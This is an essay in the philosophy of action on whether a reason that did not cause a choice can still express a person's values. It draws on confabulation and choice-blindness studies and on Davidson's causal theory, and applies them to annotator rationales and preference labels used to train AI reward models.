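# Whether a reason that did not cause a choice can still express a person's values

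## How a stated reason and a choice come apart

A stated reason is what a person sincerely says counted in favour of a choice. Listeners usually take it both as an account of how the choice came about and as a sign of what the speaker cares about. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that the account can be wrong even when the speaker is sincere. If so, it is unclear whether the reason can still express one of the speaker's values. This question in the philosophy of mind and action now also matters in practice, because companies that build AI systems train them on records of which answers people prefer, and some of those records include people's written explanations.

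### The stockings study

The best-known case came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe two studies in which they tried and failed to sway shoppers by changing the smell of garments. Posing as consumer surveyors in shops, they asked passers-by which of four articles of clothing was the best quality, and then why. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both times, people heavily favoured the rightmost article. With the stockings, they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost.

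Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) recount in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* that none of the shoppers mentioned the stockings' position. They cited qualities such as a superior knit, sheerness or elasticity. When the interviewers asked whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone said no, often with a worried look at the interviewer. Strijbos and de Bruin mention one exception, a student who was taking psychology courses.

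Nisbett and Wilson propose that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible reason to like that kind of thing and report it. This would also explain why outside observers tend to guess the same reasons. Someone who chose a pair of stockings might cite its fine knit but not its place in a row, because only the knit seems a plausible reason to like stockings.

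Newell and Shanks (2014) challenge this reading in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. They point out that the shoppers looked at the pairs one at a time, from left to right, and may have followed a simple rule: if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would always lead to the last one, on the far right. On this account, the shoppers were judging quality, and they were correct both to say so and to deny that position influenced them. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

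If the shoppers did follow that rule, none of them reported it. A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks in the same journal issue suggests that the set-up encouraged them to make up reasons. No pair was better than another, so the shoppers had no good reason to prefer one, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Judging introspection by such a case is like judging colour vision in low light. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

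These objections seriously weaken the study as evidence about self-knowledge in general. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. The study still shows that a real difference in knit did not settle anyone's choice, because all four pairs had the same knit.

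A stated reason is *causally idle* when the person would have made the same choice without it. Newell and Shanks's rule shows why we need to specify which reason we are testing. A general concern for quality may have influenced the shopper throughout, but the particular thought that the right-hand pair had the finer knit would still be idle if the shopper arrived at it only after using the rule to pick that pair.

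In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them for associations, such as the name of a detergent. Across eight target words, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the target answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Students who named Tide hardly ever mentioned the word pair. Their reasons were less peculiar. They said that it was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. All of this may have been true. Roughly half of the students who gave a target answer would presumably have given it without the cue. Experiments of this kind can therefore show that some stated reasons in a group did not cause the answers, but we can only guess which ones.

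### Confabulation, rationalisation and lying

Someone who gives a reason that did not cause their choice need not be lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition: a liar tells another person something the liar believes is false, intending that person to believe it. As far as anyone can tell, the shoppers believed what they said.

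If Nisbett and Wilson are right, these people *confabulated*, meaning that they gave a sincere but poorly grounded explanation of their own choice without being aware of what had produced it. The term comes from clinical practice. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years, and who explains his four children by saying he adopted them. Everyday confabulation doesn't require brain damage. For Bortolotti, the fault in a confabulated explanation is that it is poorly grounded. It can still be true, because a person with no access to the relevant evidence might be right by luck.

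Bortolotti also imagines three shoppers who all say they chose the rightmost pair of stockings because it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she believed it was the brightest, so she gives her real reason even though she is mistaken about the stockings. Roberto took it because of its position and then confabulated, explaining the choice by its brightness. Swati also took it because of its position, but she hears "why did you choose it?" as a request to defend the choice, so she names a feature that would ordinarily be a good reason to buy stockings, without making any claim about what moved her. Bortolotti thinks Roberto is the most plausible model of the real participants, though she does not rule out that some were like Sylvia or Swati. An interviewer could not tell the three apart from their answers alone.

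A *rationalisation* is a justification that someone builds after the fact for a choice or view that has other causes. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, give the example of Dana, whose newspaper seller gives her a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in her change. She notices at once, then thinks that a man who cannot count change should not be selling papers, that last week's papers were wet, and that everybody keeps the money in such cases. If she had watched someone else pocket the bill, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

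Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two signs that Dana is rationalising: she would have stayed about as confident in her conclusion if these particular justifications had been unavailable, and she would not have found them good enough if she had not wanted the money. They treat these as symptoms rather than a definition, since even a habitual rationaliser sometimes lands on a good argument. They also require that Dana accept, at least for the moment, that her justifications support her conclusion, so a deliberate lie does not count as rationalisation.

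Confabulation and rationalisation overlap. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, ties confabulation mainly to explaining oneself and rationalisation mainly to justifying oneself, and notes that people often do both with the same words. A rationalisation is also a confabulation when the speaker sincerely but without good grounds claims that the justification is what moved her at the time.

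### Reasons and mere causes

In Jefferson's example, a woman leaves a station in icy rain and walks past a beggar without giving him anything. Her friend comes out after her, stops, and gives him money. The contrast bothers the woman, and she thinks that the beggar would only have spent her money on drugs.

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A *normative reason* is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an act, and most philosophers take such reasons to be facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). The man's need is a normative reason to give. Harm to him from the money would be a normative reason to keep it, but only if the money really would harm him. A *motivating reason* is the consideration in the light of which a person acted. Suppose that, as she passed, the woman had in mind the nuisance of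 digging out her wallet in the rain. That was her motivating reason, whether or not it was a good one. Suppose also that she had slept badly, and that on a better day she would have stopped. Her tiredness helps to explain why she walked on, but it was a mere cause, because she never treated it as a point in favour of walking on.

Position in a row is similar to the tiredness. It helps to explain which stockings people picked, but no shopper regarded it as a merit. Jefferson suggests that people then look for a better answer because "I felt like it" or "I was in a good mood" may be accurate but gives a cause when both the listener and the speaker wanted a reason.

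The woman's remark about drugs could be a justification after the fact or a claim about why she acted. She might admit that the wallet stopped her and add that, as it happens, she did the right thing. Jefferson thinks this takes an unusual kind of detachment. More commonly, a person in her position will say that the drugs were her reason all along. In that case her stated reason did not cause her choice, although it may still be a normative reason for it if she is right about the man.

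### Preference labels, rationales and reward models

Much of the training of AI chat systems starts from choices similar to the shoppers'. A developer has a language model write two responses to a prompt and shows both to an annotator, often a paid worker, who picks the better one. The record of that pick is a *preference label*. Some projects also ask the annotator to explain the pick in a sentence or a paragraph, and this stated reason is a *rationale*. Many annotators write the rationale after choosing, which puts them in roughly the same position as the shoppers when the interviewer asked why. Other projects have annotators write their assessment before choosing.

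The developer then trains a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. The usual method relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If A scores 2 points more than B, A's chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With A ahead by 2 points, the penalty is about 0.13 if the annotator chose A and about 2.13 if the annotator chose B, so an unexpected label changes the scores much more than an expected one. The developer then trains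 the language model to produce responses that score highly. Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the labels, using the same formula.

The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. An annotator might pick the longer of two answers because it is longer, but give "more accurate" as the reason. If many annotators do the same, a reward model that learns only from the labels will learn to give longer answers higher scores. A bias towards the response on the right of the screen is less harmful if the developer shuffles the order, because it then favours no particular kind of response and mostly adds noise. Shuffling does not remove a bias towards length, because length is a property of the response itself.

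*Ground truth* is the data that a developer treats as correct when training or judging a model. In the standard procedure, the labels are the ground truth. A reward model counts as accurate when it predicts labels it has not seen before, so the annotator's choice is correct by definition. The *alignment target* is what the developer wants the system's behaviour to match, which here is what people value. Developers who use labels as ground truth assume that choices are a good guide to what people value. If the annotator's rationale is a better guide, training should give it more weight than the choice when the two conflict.

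### Two questions

A stated reason that does not explain a choice may still show what the person values. Explaining a choice and showing a value are easy to confuse because a stated reason often does both in ordinary life. A shopper who says she chose a pair of stockings for its knit is wrong about what settled her choice, and wrong that the pair had the better knit. She may still care about knit, look for it whenever she buys stockings, and pay more to get it. Jefferson remarks that the shoppers' reasons were far from random, because they matched criteria that a person might well apply to clothes.

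We also cannot assume that a reason that did not cause a choice does express the person's values. In the Brains Blog's *Confabulation*, Bortolotti imagines herself recommending Tim over Arya for a research post because Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience. In fact, Arya equals him on both counts, and an unnoticed bias about her ethnicity and appearance produced the preference. The recruiter may value experience and have hired for it many times, or may mention it only because respectable recruiters are supposed to. Learning that bias drove the decision does not show which is true. According to Bortolotti, such an explanation makes the bias harder to detect, but it also connects the decision to a wider set of values that may guide what the recruiter does next.

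A stated reason can also be the true cause of a choice without expressing the person's values. If the woman at the station admits that she could not be bothered to find her wallet, she correctly explains what she did, but few people would take the remark as a statement of her values.

Three accounts of giving a reason differ on whether a reason that did not cause a choice can still express a person's values. According to the *causal view*, a stated reason reveals a person's values only if it helped cause the choice. According to the *endorsement view*, a stated reason expresses a value if the person would stand behind it on reflection, whatever caused the choice. According to the *constitutive view*, giving a reason can partly make it the person's own by committing them to act on it later.

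## The causal view: a reason counts only if it moved the person

### Davidson's argument

The causal view comes from a theory of how reasons explain actions. Around 1960, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a person's reason makes an action intelligible without causing it. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued against them in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, credits Davidson's paper with much of the causal theory's later dominance, but thinks the paper's main argument is far from conclusive.

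According to Davidson, a person has a reason for an action when they have a *pro attitude* towards actions of some kind and believe that the action is of that kind. The term is deliberately broad, covering passing urges as well as moral views and lifelong values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Together, the want and the belief show what counted in favour of going from Larry's point of view.

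But a want and a belief can fit an action without explaining it. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut, the soda was a reason for him to go but not the reason he went. According to Davidson, the difference is that the want and belief about the haircut caused him to go, while those about the soda did not.

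As Kietzmann points out, Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation. Davidson claims that nobody has a better proposal than causation for what separates the two reasons, but he does not prove that nothing else could. Philosophers now call the demand for a better proposal "Davidson's challenge".

Under this theory, people can be mistaken about why they acted. Davidson imagines a man who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The man may be wrong about which motive made him do it, particularly since one is more pleasant to believe in. If he says he did it to spare Charles pain, he may be naming a wish he really has but giving a false account of why he killed him.

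### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson later saw that a fitting desire and belief can cause a movement without the person acting for that reason. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

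The causal chain can also go wrong outside the person. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. He fired on purpose and got the result he wanted, yet it would be odd to say he killed the victim intentionally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to repair the causal view. Some philosophers require that an intention be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require that the movement respond to new information. For example, a climber who let go on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope turned out to be sticky. Harry Frankfurt argued that the cause must keep guiding the movement as it happens. For cases like the pigs, a promising condition is that events roughly follow the person's plan. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action.

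His failure to do so matters less here than it might seem. In *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) reads the 1963 paper as giving only necessary conditions. On this reading, a person acts for a reason only if it causes the action, but causing the action may not be enough. The causal view of stated reasons also treats causation as necessary, not sufficient. But it still needs to exclude deviant cases. An annotator might care so much about accuracy that she becomes nervous and clicks on the wrong response. Her concern for accuracy caused the label, but we would learn nothing good about the response from that.

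### Answers that do without causes

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) offers the best-known alternative. On Kietzmann's reconstruction, a person acting intentionally knows what she is doing, and why, without observing herself or inferring it from evidence. Anscombe calls this *practical knowledge*. The reason a person acts on is the one included in this knowledge. Larry knows he is going for a haircut, so the soda is a reason he has but does not act on.

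Confabulation is a problem for this answer. A shopper who says she chose the stockings for their knit also replies without consulting evidence. If she is wrong, she did not know her reason, because nobody can know something false. But something other than her reply must make it wrong, and Anscombe's opponents will say that this is the cause of her choice.

Kietzmann therefore adds a proposal from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright that the real reason is the one that agrees with the person's self-understanding and best fits their character and biography. This would expose some confabulations, but not that of a recruiter who has hired for experience for years and cites it again the one time bias determines the choice.

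A third reply uses counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. In an example from Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. Its healthiness was her reason if she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even had it not been delicious. Löhrer and Sehon hold that the purposive structure of her action makes these claims true, without any need for a causal relation. An investigator who wants to know whether a stated reason was idle doesn't have to settle that dispute, because a causalist would also ask whether Mary would still have eaten the asparagus.

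### From explaining acts to identifying values

Davidson was writing about actions, but his pro attitudes include values, so his account extends easily to them. If a donor gave money because she thinks the rich owe something to the poor, then explaining the gift also identifies a moral view she holds. On the causal view, this is how we learn what people care about from their stated reasons. The reason identifies an attitude, and the choice shows that the attitude influenced what the person did. If the attitude played no part in the choice, we have only the speaker's word for it. Some methods for training AI systems on rationales rely on the same assumption.

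People's stated reasons may be weak evidence of what they value. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. A shopper gives up nothing by saying that she cares about fair wages, but she does give up something if she pays two dollars more for a shirt from a better employer. People also like to cite respectable values, whether or not they hold them. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, quotes a case from the marketing writer Vance Packard. An advertising agency asked people why they did not buy kippered herring. The main answer was that they disliked the taste, but 40 percent of those who said this had never tasted kippers.

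The other main argument for the causal view is that knowing what caused a choice helps us predict later behaviour. Davidson thought of a pro attitude as a disposition, which Kietzmann compares to the solubility of a sugar cube because it shows itself whenever the conditions are right. If a liking for fine knit moved the shopper today, we can expect it to move her next week in another shop, where the pairs really differ and lie in a different order. If the display moved her and she then said the first thing that came to mind, we have much less basis for predicting what she will choose. Anyone who has to choose on her behalf therefore has good reason to find out what moved her.

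### Why a position bias is not a value

A position bias also predicts later behaviour, so predicting behaviour cannot be enough to make something a value. Sandis remarks that supermarkets have applied Nisbett and Wilson's theories to product placement with impressive results. A shopkeeper who knew only that customers favour the right-hand end of a table could forecast sales quite well. If every cause that predicts choices were a value, these customers would value a product for being on the right.

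Davidson's theory avoids this result because it requires that the attitude both caused the choice and was in favour of something the person saw in the option. Position caused the shopper's choice, but it was not something she favoured. She would not have crossed the room to take her stockings from the right, paid more for them, or felt any loss if an assistant had laid out the same pairs in reverse. Someone who values a fine knit, by contrast, looks for it and changes her mind on learning that another pair is finer. If a superstitious shopper believed that the right-hand pair brought luck, position would be among her reasons.

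Even a pro attitude that moves someone may not be a value. Davidson mentions a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing, even when he gives in. The yen could explain why he drinks the paint, but it would be strange to say he values drinking paint. So the causal view is most plausible as a claim about what a stated reason needs in order to count, which leaves open what else valuing involves.

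### Testing whether a reason was idle

To test a stated reason, an investigator changes the factor it names, keeps everything else fixed, and sees whether the choice changes. If Larry still sets out after hearing that Gus has run out of cream soda, but stays at home on hearing that Gus no longer cuts hair, then the haircut moved him and the soda did not.

To test whether a factor moved someone, an investigator often has to change what the person believes about it. If people avoid kippers because they believe they taste bad, but have never tried them, improving the taste may not lead them to buy any. In the stockings study, there was no difference in knit to remove, so a direct test would have meant telling shoppers that all four pairs were identical and seeing whether they still chose the same one. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence suggests that position made a difference, but the belief about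 knit could have made a difference too, just as a fire can depend on both a spark and dry wood.

An effect found across a group also doesn't show which individuals it affected, as with the students who named Tide. If 100 people chose among four identical pairs, an even split would put 25 on the rightmost pair. Say 40 take it instead. If position only draws people towards the right, it changed about 15 of those 40 choices, and some of the other 25 people may have chosen for the reason they gave.

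The test can mislead even for one person, if two causes were each enough to produce the choice. Perhaps Mary cares so much about her health that she would eat the asparagus even if it tasted of nothing, and likes it so much that she would eat it even if it did her no good. Each reason then counts as idle because it made no difference, yet she would not have eaten if both had been missing. An investigator could discover this by removing both at once, but only after thinking of the second one. A reason that made no difference may therefore still have been a cause, and a careful defender of the causal view will not dismiss it on this test alone.

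Something similar happens when people have spare justifications ready. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that even highly motivated reasoners may have to abandon a conclusion if they cannot find a minimally plausible justification for it. Dana did not need the thought about last week's wet papers to keep the newspaper seller's $20 bill, because she had other excuses. If she had had no excuse, she might have handed the money back.

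Researchers can do better by watching one person make many choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in several attributes, as rental homes differ in size and price, and then report how they thought they had chosen. They used computational models to infer each person's actual process from the choices, and compared it with the person's report. Over five studies, they found that people often knew how they had chosen, and were more accurate than informed observers. The comparison with observers counts especially against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their own choices by the same kind of guesswork an outsider would use.

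A student thesis on food choice by Farber (2026) offers contrary evidence. Only 12.9 percent of its 471 participants ranked the attribute that had counted most in their choices as most important. With nine attributes, random guessing would have matched about 11 percent of the time. But each participant made just 27 choices, which is very few for estimating nine weights, and errors in those estimates could account for many of the mismatches. The five studies by Morris and colleagues are better evidence, but they too describe how a person generally chooses. Someone who usually chooses flats by price may still have picked a particular one for its view.

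The wording of a reason is a poor guide to whether it caused the choice. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected. Many people fail to notice and explain why they chose the option now in front of them. If they cite a feature that only this option has, that feature cannot have caused their original choice. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared explanations of swapped and unswapped choices, using word counts and a statistical method for comparing the meaning of texts, and found very few differences.

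### Sandis's objection

Sandis argues that psychologists who call people's reasons confabulated have often confused the consideration a person acted on, which he calls an *agential reason*, with whatever explains why that consideration persuaded them. His example is Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit, although his moods affect what he sees in them. In one mood he finds a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, and in another he might have found it imaginative. Sandis denies that the mood is Moody's "real reason" for a low grade. Moody marked the essay down because it seemed pedestrian to him, and the mood explains why it seemed so.

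If the same is true of the stockings, position led the shoppers to believe that one pair was better, and they chose it for that supposed quality. Like Bortolotti's Sylvia, they were right about themselves but mistaken about the goods. Sandis blames some of the confusion on the word "reason". BSE can be the reason for a cow's death without being the cow's reason for dying. In the same way, the colour of a package may be the reason for a purchase without being the buyer's reason for making it.

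He also argues that fancy packaging sells a product only by making people believe that the product is good, so their belief helps cause the purchase. The reason they report would have no effect only if the packaging made them buy regardless of what they took their reason to be.

On the causal view, the reason given by a shopper like Bortolotti's Roberto still does not count, because he took the pair first and found the reason afterwards. Keeling (2018) argues in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* that people confabulate because they want to meet an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably by citing motivating reasons. A shopper could feel that obligation even if she had chosen with no particular consideration in mind.

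Sandis has a better case in another of Packard's stories. Researchers gave housewives identical detergent in three differently coloured boxes and asked them, after a few weeks of use, which was best for delicate clothing. The women said the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and the one in the blue box often left clothes looking dirty. It is easy to believe that the colour of the box changed what the women thought they saw in the wash, and that they judged the detergents on that basis.

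Sandis accepts that people sometimes give reasons that did not move them. In interviews by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people hear about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of birth control and come to no harm. Most people judge it wrong, citing birth defects or damage to the relationship. When the interviewer shows that a reason does not apply, they drop it but keep the verdict. Sandis concludes that they hold this belief for no reason. He does not count disgust as their hidden reason, because they did not treat it as a ground for the belief. Other writers use "reason" more broadly, so the dispute is partly about what the word means. The Brains Blog's *Explanatory vs. Defensive reasons* calls the psychological factors behind a verdict "explanatory reasons", even when people have no access to them, and calls what people offer in support "defensive reasons".

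More is at stake when we want to infer values. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) in which participants assessed college applicants. Some applicants had high test scores and a mediocre school record, and others had the reverse. Participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rate Black applicants lower. When the researchers then asked what matters most in admissions, these participants tended to favour either test scores or school achievement, whichever was weaker for the Black applicant.

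Sandis could say that they acted on a real consideration and that prejudice explains why it weighed so heavily with them. But it would be rash to conclude that any one of them values test scores, since the same person would probably have ranked scores lower if the Black applicant's strengths had been different. Sandis's distinction can answer the objection that a stated reason played no part in the choice, but it doesn't make that reason a good guide to what the person will favour next time.

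### The missing premise

Suppose the shopper's reason really had no effect on her choice. She would have chosen the same pair if she had never thought about knit, and no other test suggests that the thought played any part. The causal view is then right that she did not choose the stockings for their knit. But we need a further premise to conclude that she does not value knit.

Davidson's argument does not show that a reason must cause a choice to express a person's values. It starts from the fact that people can have reasons they do not act on, and having a reason, in his sense, includes having a pro attitude. If Larry had told us that he went to Gus for the cream soda, he would have been wrong about why he went, but he did want the soda. Davidson also denies that we can define a desire by the actions it explains, since people also show their desires in their feelings and in other things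 they do.

The premise that people value only what moves them in the choice at hand is too strong. A woman who cares about honesty may tell a white lie to spare a friend's feelings and still value honesty as she does so. A more plausible premise is that a value must move a person at some time, given the opportunity. This weaker premise still links values to later behaviour, but it does not rule out a reason as an expression of someone's values just because it failed to move her once. To decide that, we would have to know what the shopper does when the pairs in front of her really differ in knit.

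A defender of the causal view could grant all this but object that, even if the shopper does value knit, her reason is no evidence of it, because she would have said the same thing whatever she valued. Whether she would have depends on why she said it. If she gave the first respectable answer that any shopper might give, we learn only what people generally think makes stockings good. But if knit came to mind because she has been checking for it for years, her answer is some evidence of what she values, even though it had no effect on which pair she took.

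## What an idle reason can reveal: tracing where the reason came from

If knit had no effect on which stockings the shopper took, something else led her to mention it. She may care about knit, but she could have made the same remark because she knew knit is the sort of thing people mention, wanted something to say in favor of the pair in her hand, or hoped the interviewer would think her sensible.

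### The causes of a stated reason

Suppose an annotator compares two AI responses, clicks on the right-hand one because it is on the right, and writes "more accurate" as her rationale. We can draw this as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. An arrow runs from the response's position to her choice. Her reason is idle because no arrow runs to the choice from her concern for accuracy, if she has any, or from the words she writes afterwards.

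Four arrows lead to the rationale. The first comes from her values, because people who care about accuracy tend to think of it and look for it. The second comes from shared ideas of what counts as a good reason. Nearly everyone knows that an AI system should be accurate, including people who hardly care whether it is. The third comes from the choice, since she has to find something good about the right-hand response. She would have had to praise the other one if the two had appeared in reverse order. The fourth comes from her audience, such as an employer who reads the rationales and has told annotators to watch for errors.

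Most rationales probably have several of these causes. So even if an annotator was defending her choice or repeating what everyone says, her values may still have influenced what she wrote.

### When an idle reason is evidence of a value

An idle reason is evidence that someone holds a value only if people who hold the value give that reason more often than people who do not, when both have made the same choice. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Among people who made a given choice:

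odds after reading the reason = odds before × P(reason | holds the value) / P(reason | does not hold it)

The vertical bar means "given that the person". If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose 100 annotators all pick the right-hand response only because of its position, and half of them value accuracy. If 80 percent of those who value accuracy write "more accurate" as their reason, and 40 percent of the others do, then 40 of the 60 annotators who write it value accuracy. The probability that an annotator who writes the phrase values accuracy is therefore 67 percent, up from 50 percent. Leaving the phrase out is also informative, because only 10 of the 40 annotators who write something else value accuracy.

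Now suppose the employer tells everyone to judge responses on accuracy, and the annotators who don't care about accuracy also start writing "more accurate" 80 percent of the time. Then 40 annotators in each group write it, so the probability that someone who writes it cares about accuracy stays at 50 percent. Nobody's values or choices have changed, but the rationale no longer helps us tell the annotators apart.

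Everyone makes the same choice for the same irrelevant reason, so the choice gives no information about values in either case. With the first set of numbers, the idle reason is therefore better evidence of what an annotator values than the choice is.

We have to hold the choice fixed because otherwise a reason can look more informative than it is. Suppose that values do affect the choice: 40 of the 50 people who value accuracy pick the more accurate response, and so do 20 of the other 50. Everyone who picks it then writes "more accurate", just to have a reason to give. Again, 67 percent of the writers value accuracy, but the writers are the same people who picked that response, so a developer could have learned as much from the labels alone.

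The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on how unusual the reason is. A phrase written by 8 percent of the people who value accuracy and 4 percent of those who don't would also raise the probability to 67 percent. But a very common reason cannot be strong evidence. If 80 percent of the people who don't value accuracy write "more accurate", only 50 of the 90 people who write it value accuracy, or 56 percent, even if everyone who values accuracy writes it.

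The ratio could also be reversed. People who care a great deal about accuracy may be reluctant to call a response accurate without checking it. If only 20 percent of them wrote the phrase, compared with 40 percent of everyone else, someone who wrote it would have a 33 percent chance of valuing accuracy, so the rationale would be evidence against their valuing it.

All these rates are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would need to measure people's values separately from the reasons they give, for instance by recording which response each annotator picks when the responses differ in accuracy and their order varies.

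### What anyone would say

The best-known evidence that shared ideas shape stated reasons comes from people who were not making the choice. Nisbett and Wilson report that the psychologists Latané and Darley found people less likely to help a stranger in distress when others were present. Participants insisted that the other people had not affected them, and people who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

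Nisbett and his colleague Bellows made a closer comparison. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said the applicant was attractive, was an excellent student, had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how far each factor had influenced them. Observers who never saw the file answered similar questions from one-line descriptions, such as how knowing that a person was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

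The two groups' average answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.77 for flexibility to 0.99 for intelligence. On intelligence, both groups were right about what had influenced the readers. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports had almost no positive relation to the actual effects, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups used the same theories about what affects such judgements, many of which came from their culture.

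These reports were about influences, not values, but people could easily draw reasons from the same shared theories. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties. They might use private information only to check quickly that the guests did not include anyone they strongly disliked.

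That check matters more for our question than for theirs. If people run through the usual reasons and drop those that clearly don't fit them, a shopper who has never cared about knit might skip that reason and mention the colour. Her reason would still come from a shared set, but people who care about knit would cite it more often than people who don't.

The observer comparison cannot rule this out, because it compared group averages. In the first annotator example, 60 percent of people write "more accurate". An outsider could guess that figure exactly without knowing which people would write the phrase, and the phrase would still be evidence of a value. Researchers tried to refine the comparison, but Johansson et al. recount that the debate soon stalled, partly because nobody could establish how much introspection had contributed to a report.

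Morris and colleagues instead matched each observer to one participant, who had reported how they chose between homes or films. The observer saw all 100 of the participant's choices, estimated how much weight that person had given each attribute, and earned more money for being accurate. For homes, the participants' own reports had an average correlation of 0.80 with the weights that best fitted their choices, and the observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower. For films, the averages were 0.57 for participants and 0.32 for observers. Observers did no better when they resembled the participant in age, background and so on, which counts against the idea that participants were just applying theories about people like themselves.

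People asked about their own choices can therefore draw on knowledge that outsiders lack. But the weights in these studies had shaped the choices, so most of the reports were not idle. When position determined a choice, the person explaining it might draw on the same private knowledge or might just give the reason anyone would give.

### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original choice-blindness experiment. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials (13 percent), and in at most 26 percent when everything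 they said in interviews afterwards is counted. When the researchers described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, 84 percent thought they would have spotted the swap.

Some of the reasons fitted only the new face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. These people found their reasons by looking at the new face, believing they had chosen it. Other reasons fitted only the original face. For example, someone praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. These people's reasons still drew on something from their first choice after the photographs were swapped.

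A reason someone gives for a face they didn't choose may still draw on their tastes. In the 2006 study by Johansson et al., one participant explained a swapped photograph by saying that they liked big eyes, which may well be true. Neither study tested whether such remarks are evidence of a taste. That would require learning from people's other choices who likes big eyes, and then comparing how often those people and everyone else mention them.

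The 2006 study contains weak evidence that people's real preferences affected what they said. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, positive adjectives made up 4.7 percent of their words about faces they had chosen and 3.7 percent of their words about swapped ones. But this difference did not appear in the 2005 reports, and only two of about fifty word-count comparisons reached statistical significance, roughly what chance alone would produce.

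Swaps also work on moral opinions. Keeling describes a survey by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), who had people rate their agreement with ethical statements and then secretly reversed some of the statements. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of two reversed positions as their own. Two people had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. After the reversal, they explained why they held the opposite view, saying that innocent people should never be hurt.

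These two people may still care about the innocent, since someone can think that harm to innocent people is sometimes permissible and still regard it as terrible. Their reason is weak evidence of their values because almost everyone cares about the innocent, and almost anyone defending that position would say so. We can learn little from it about what sets these two people apart, and nothing about how much harm they would accept for the sake of something else.

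Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to AI annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. In four of the 20 comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection, and asked them to justify the choice. The page did not let them compare the two responses. The annotators did not object in 91 percent of the 200 swapped trials.

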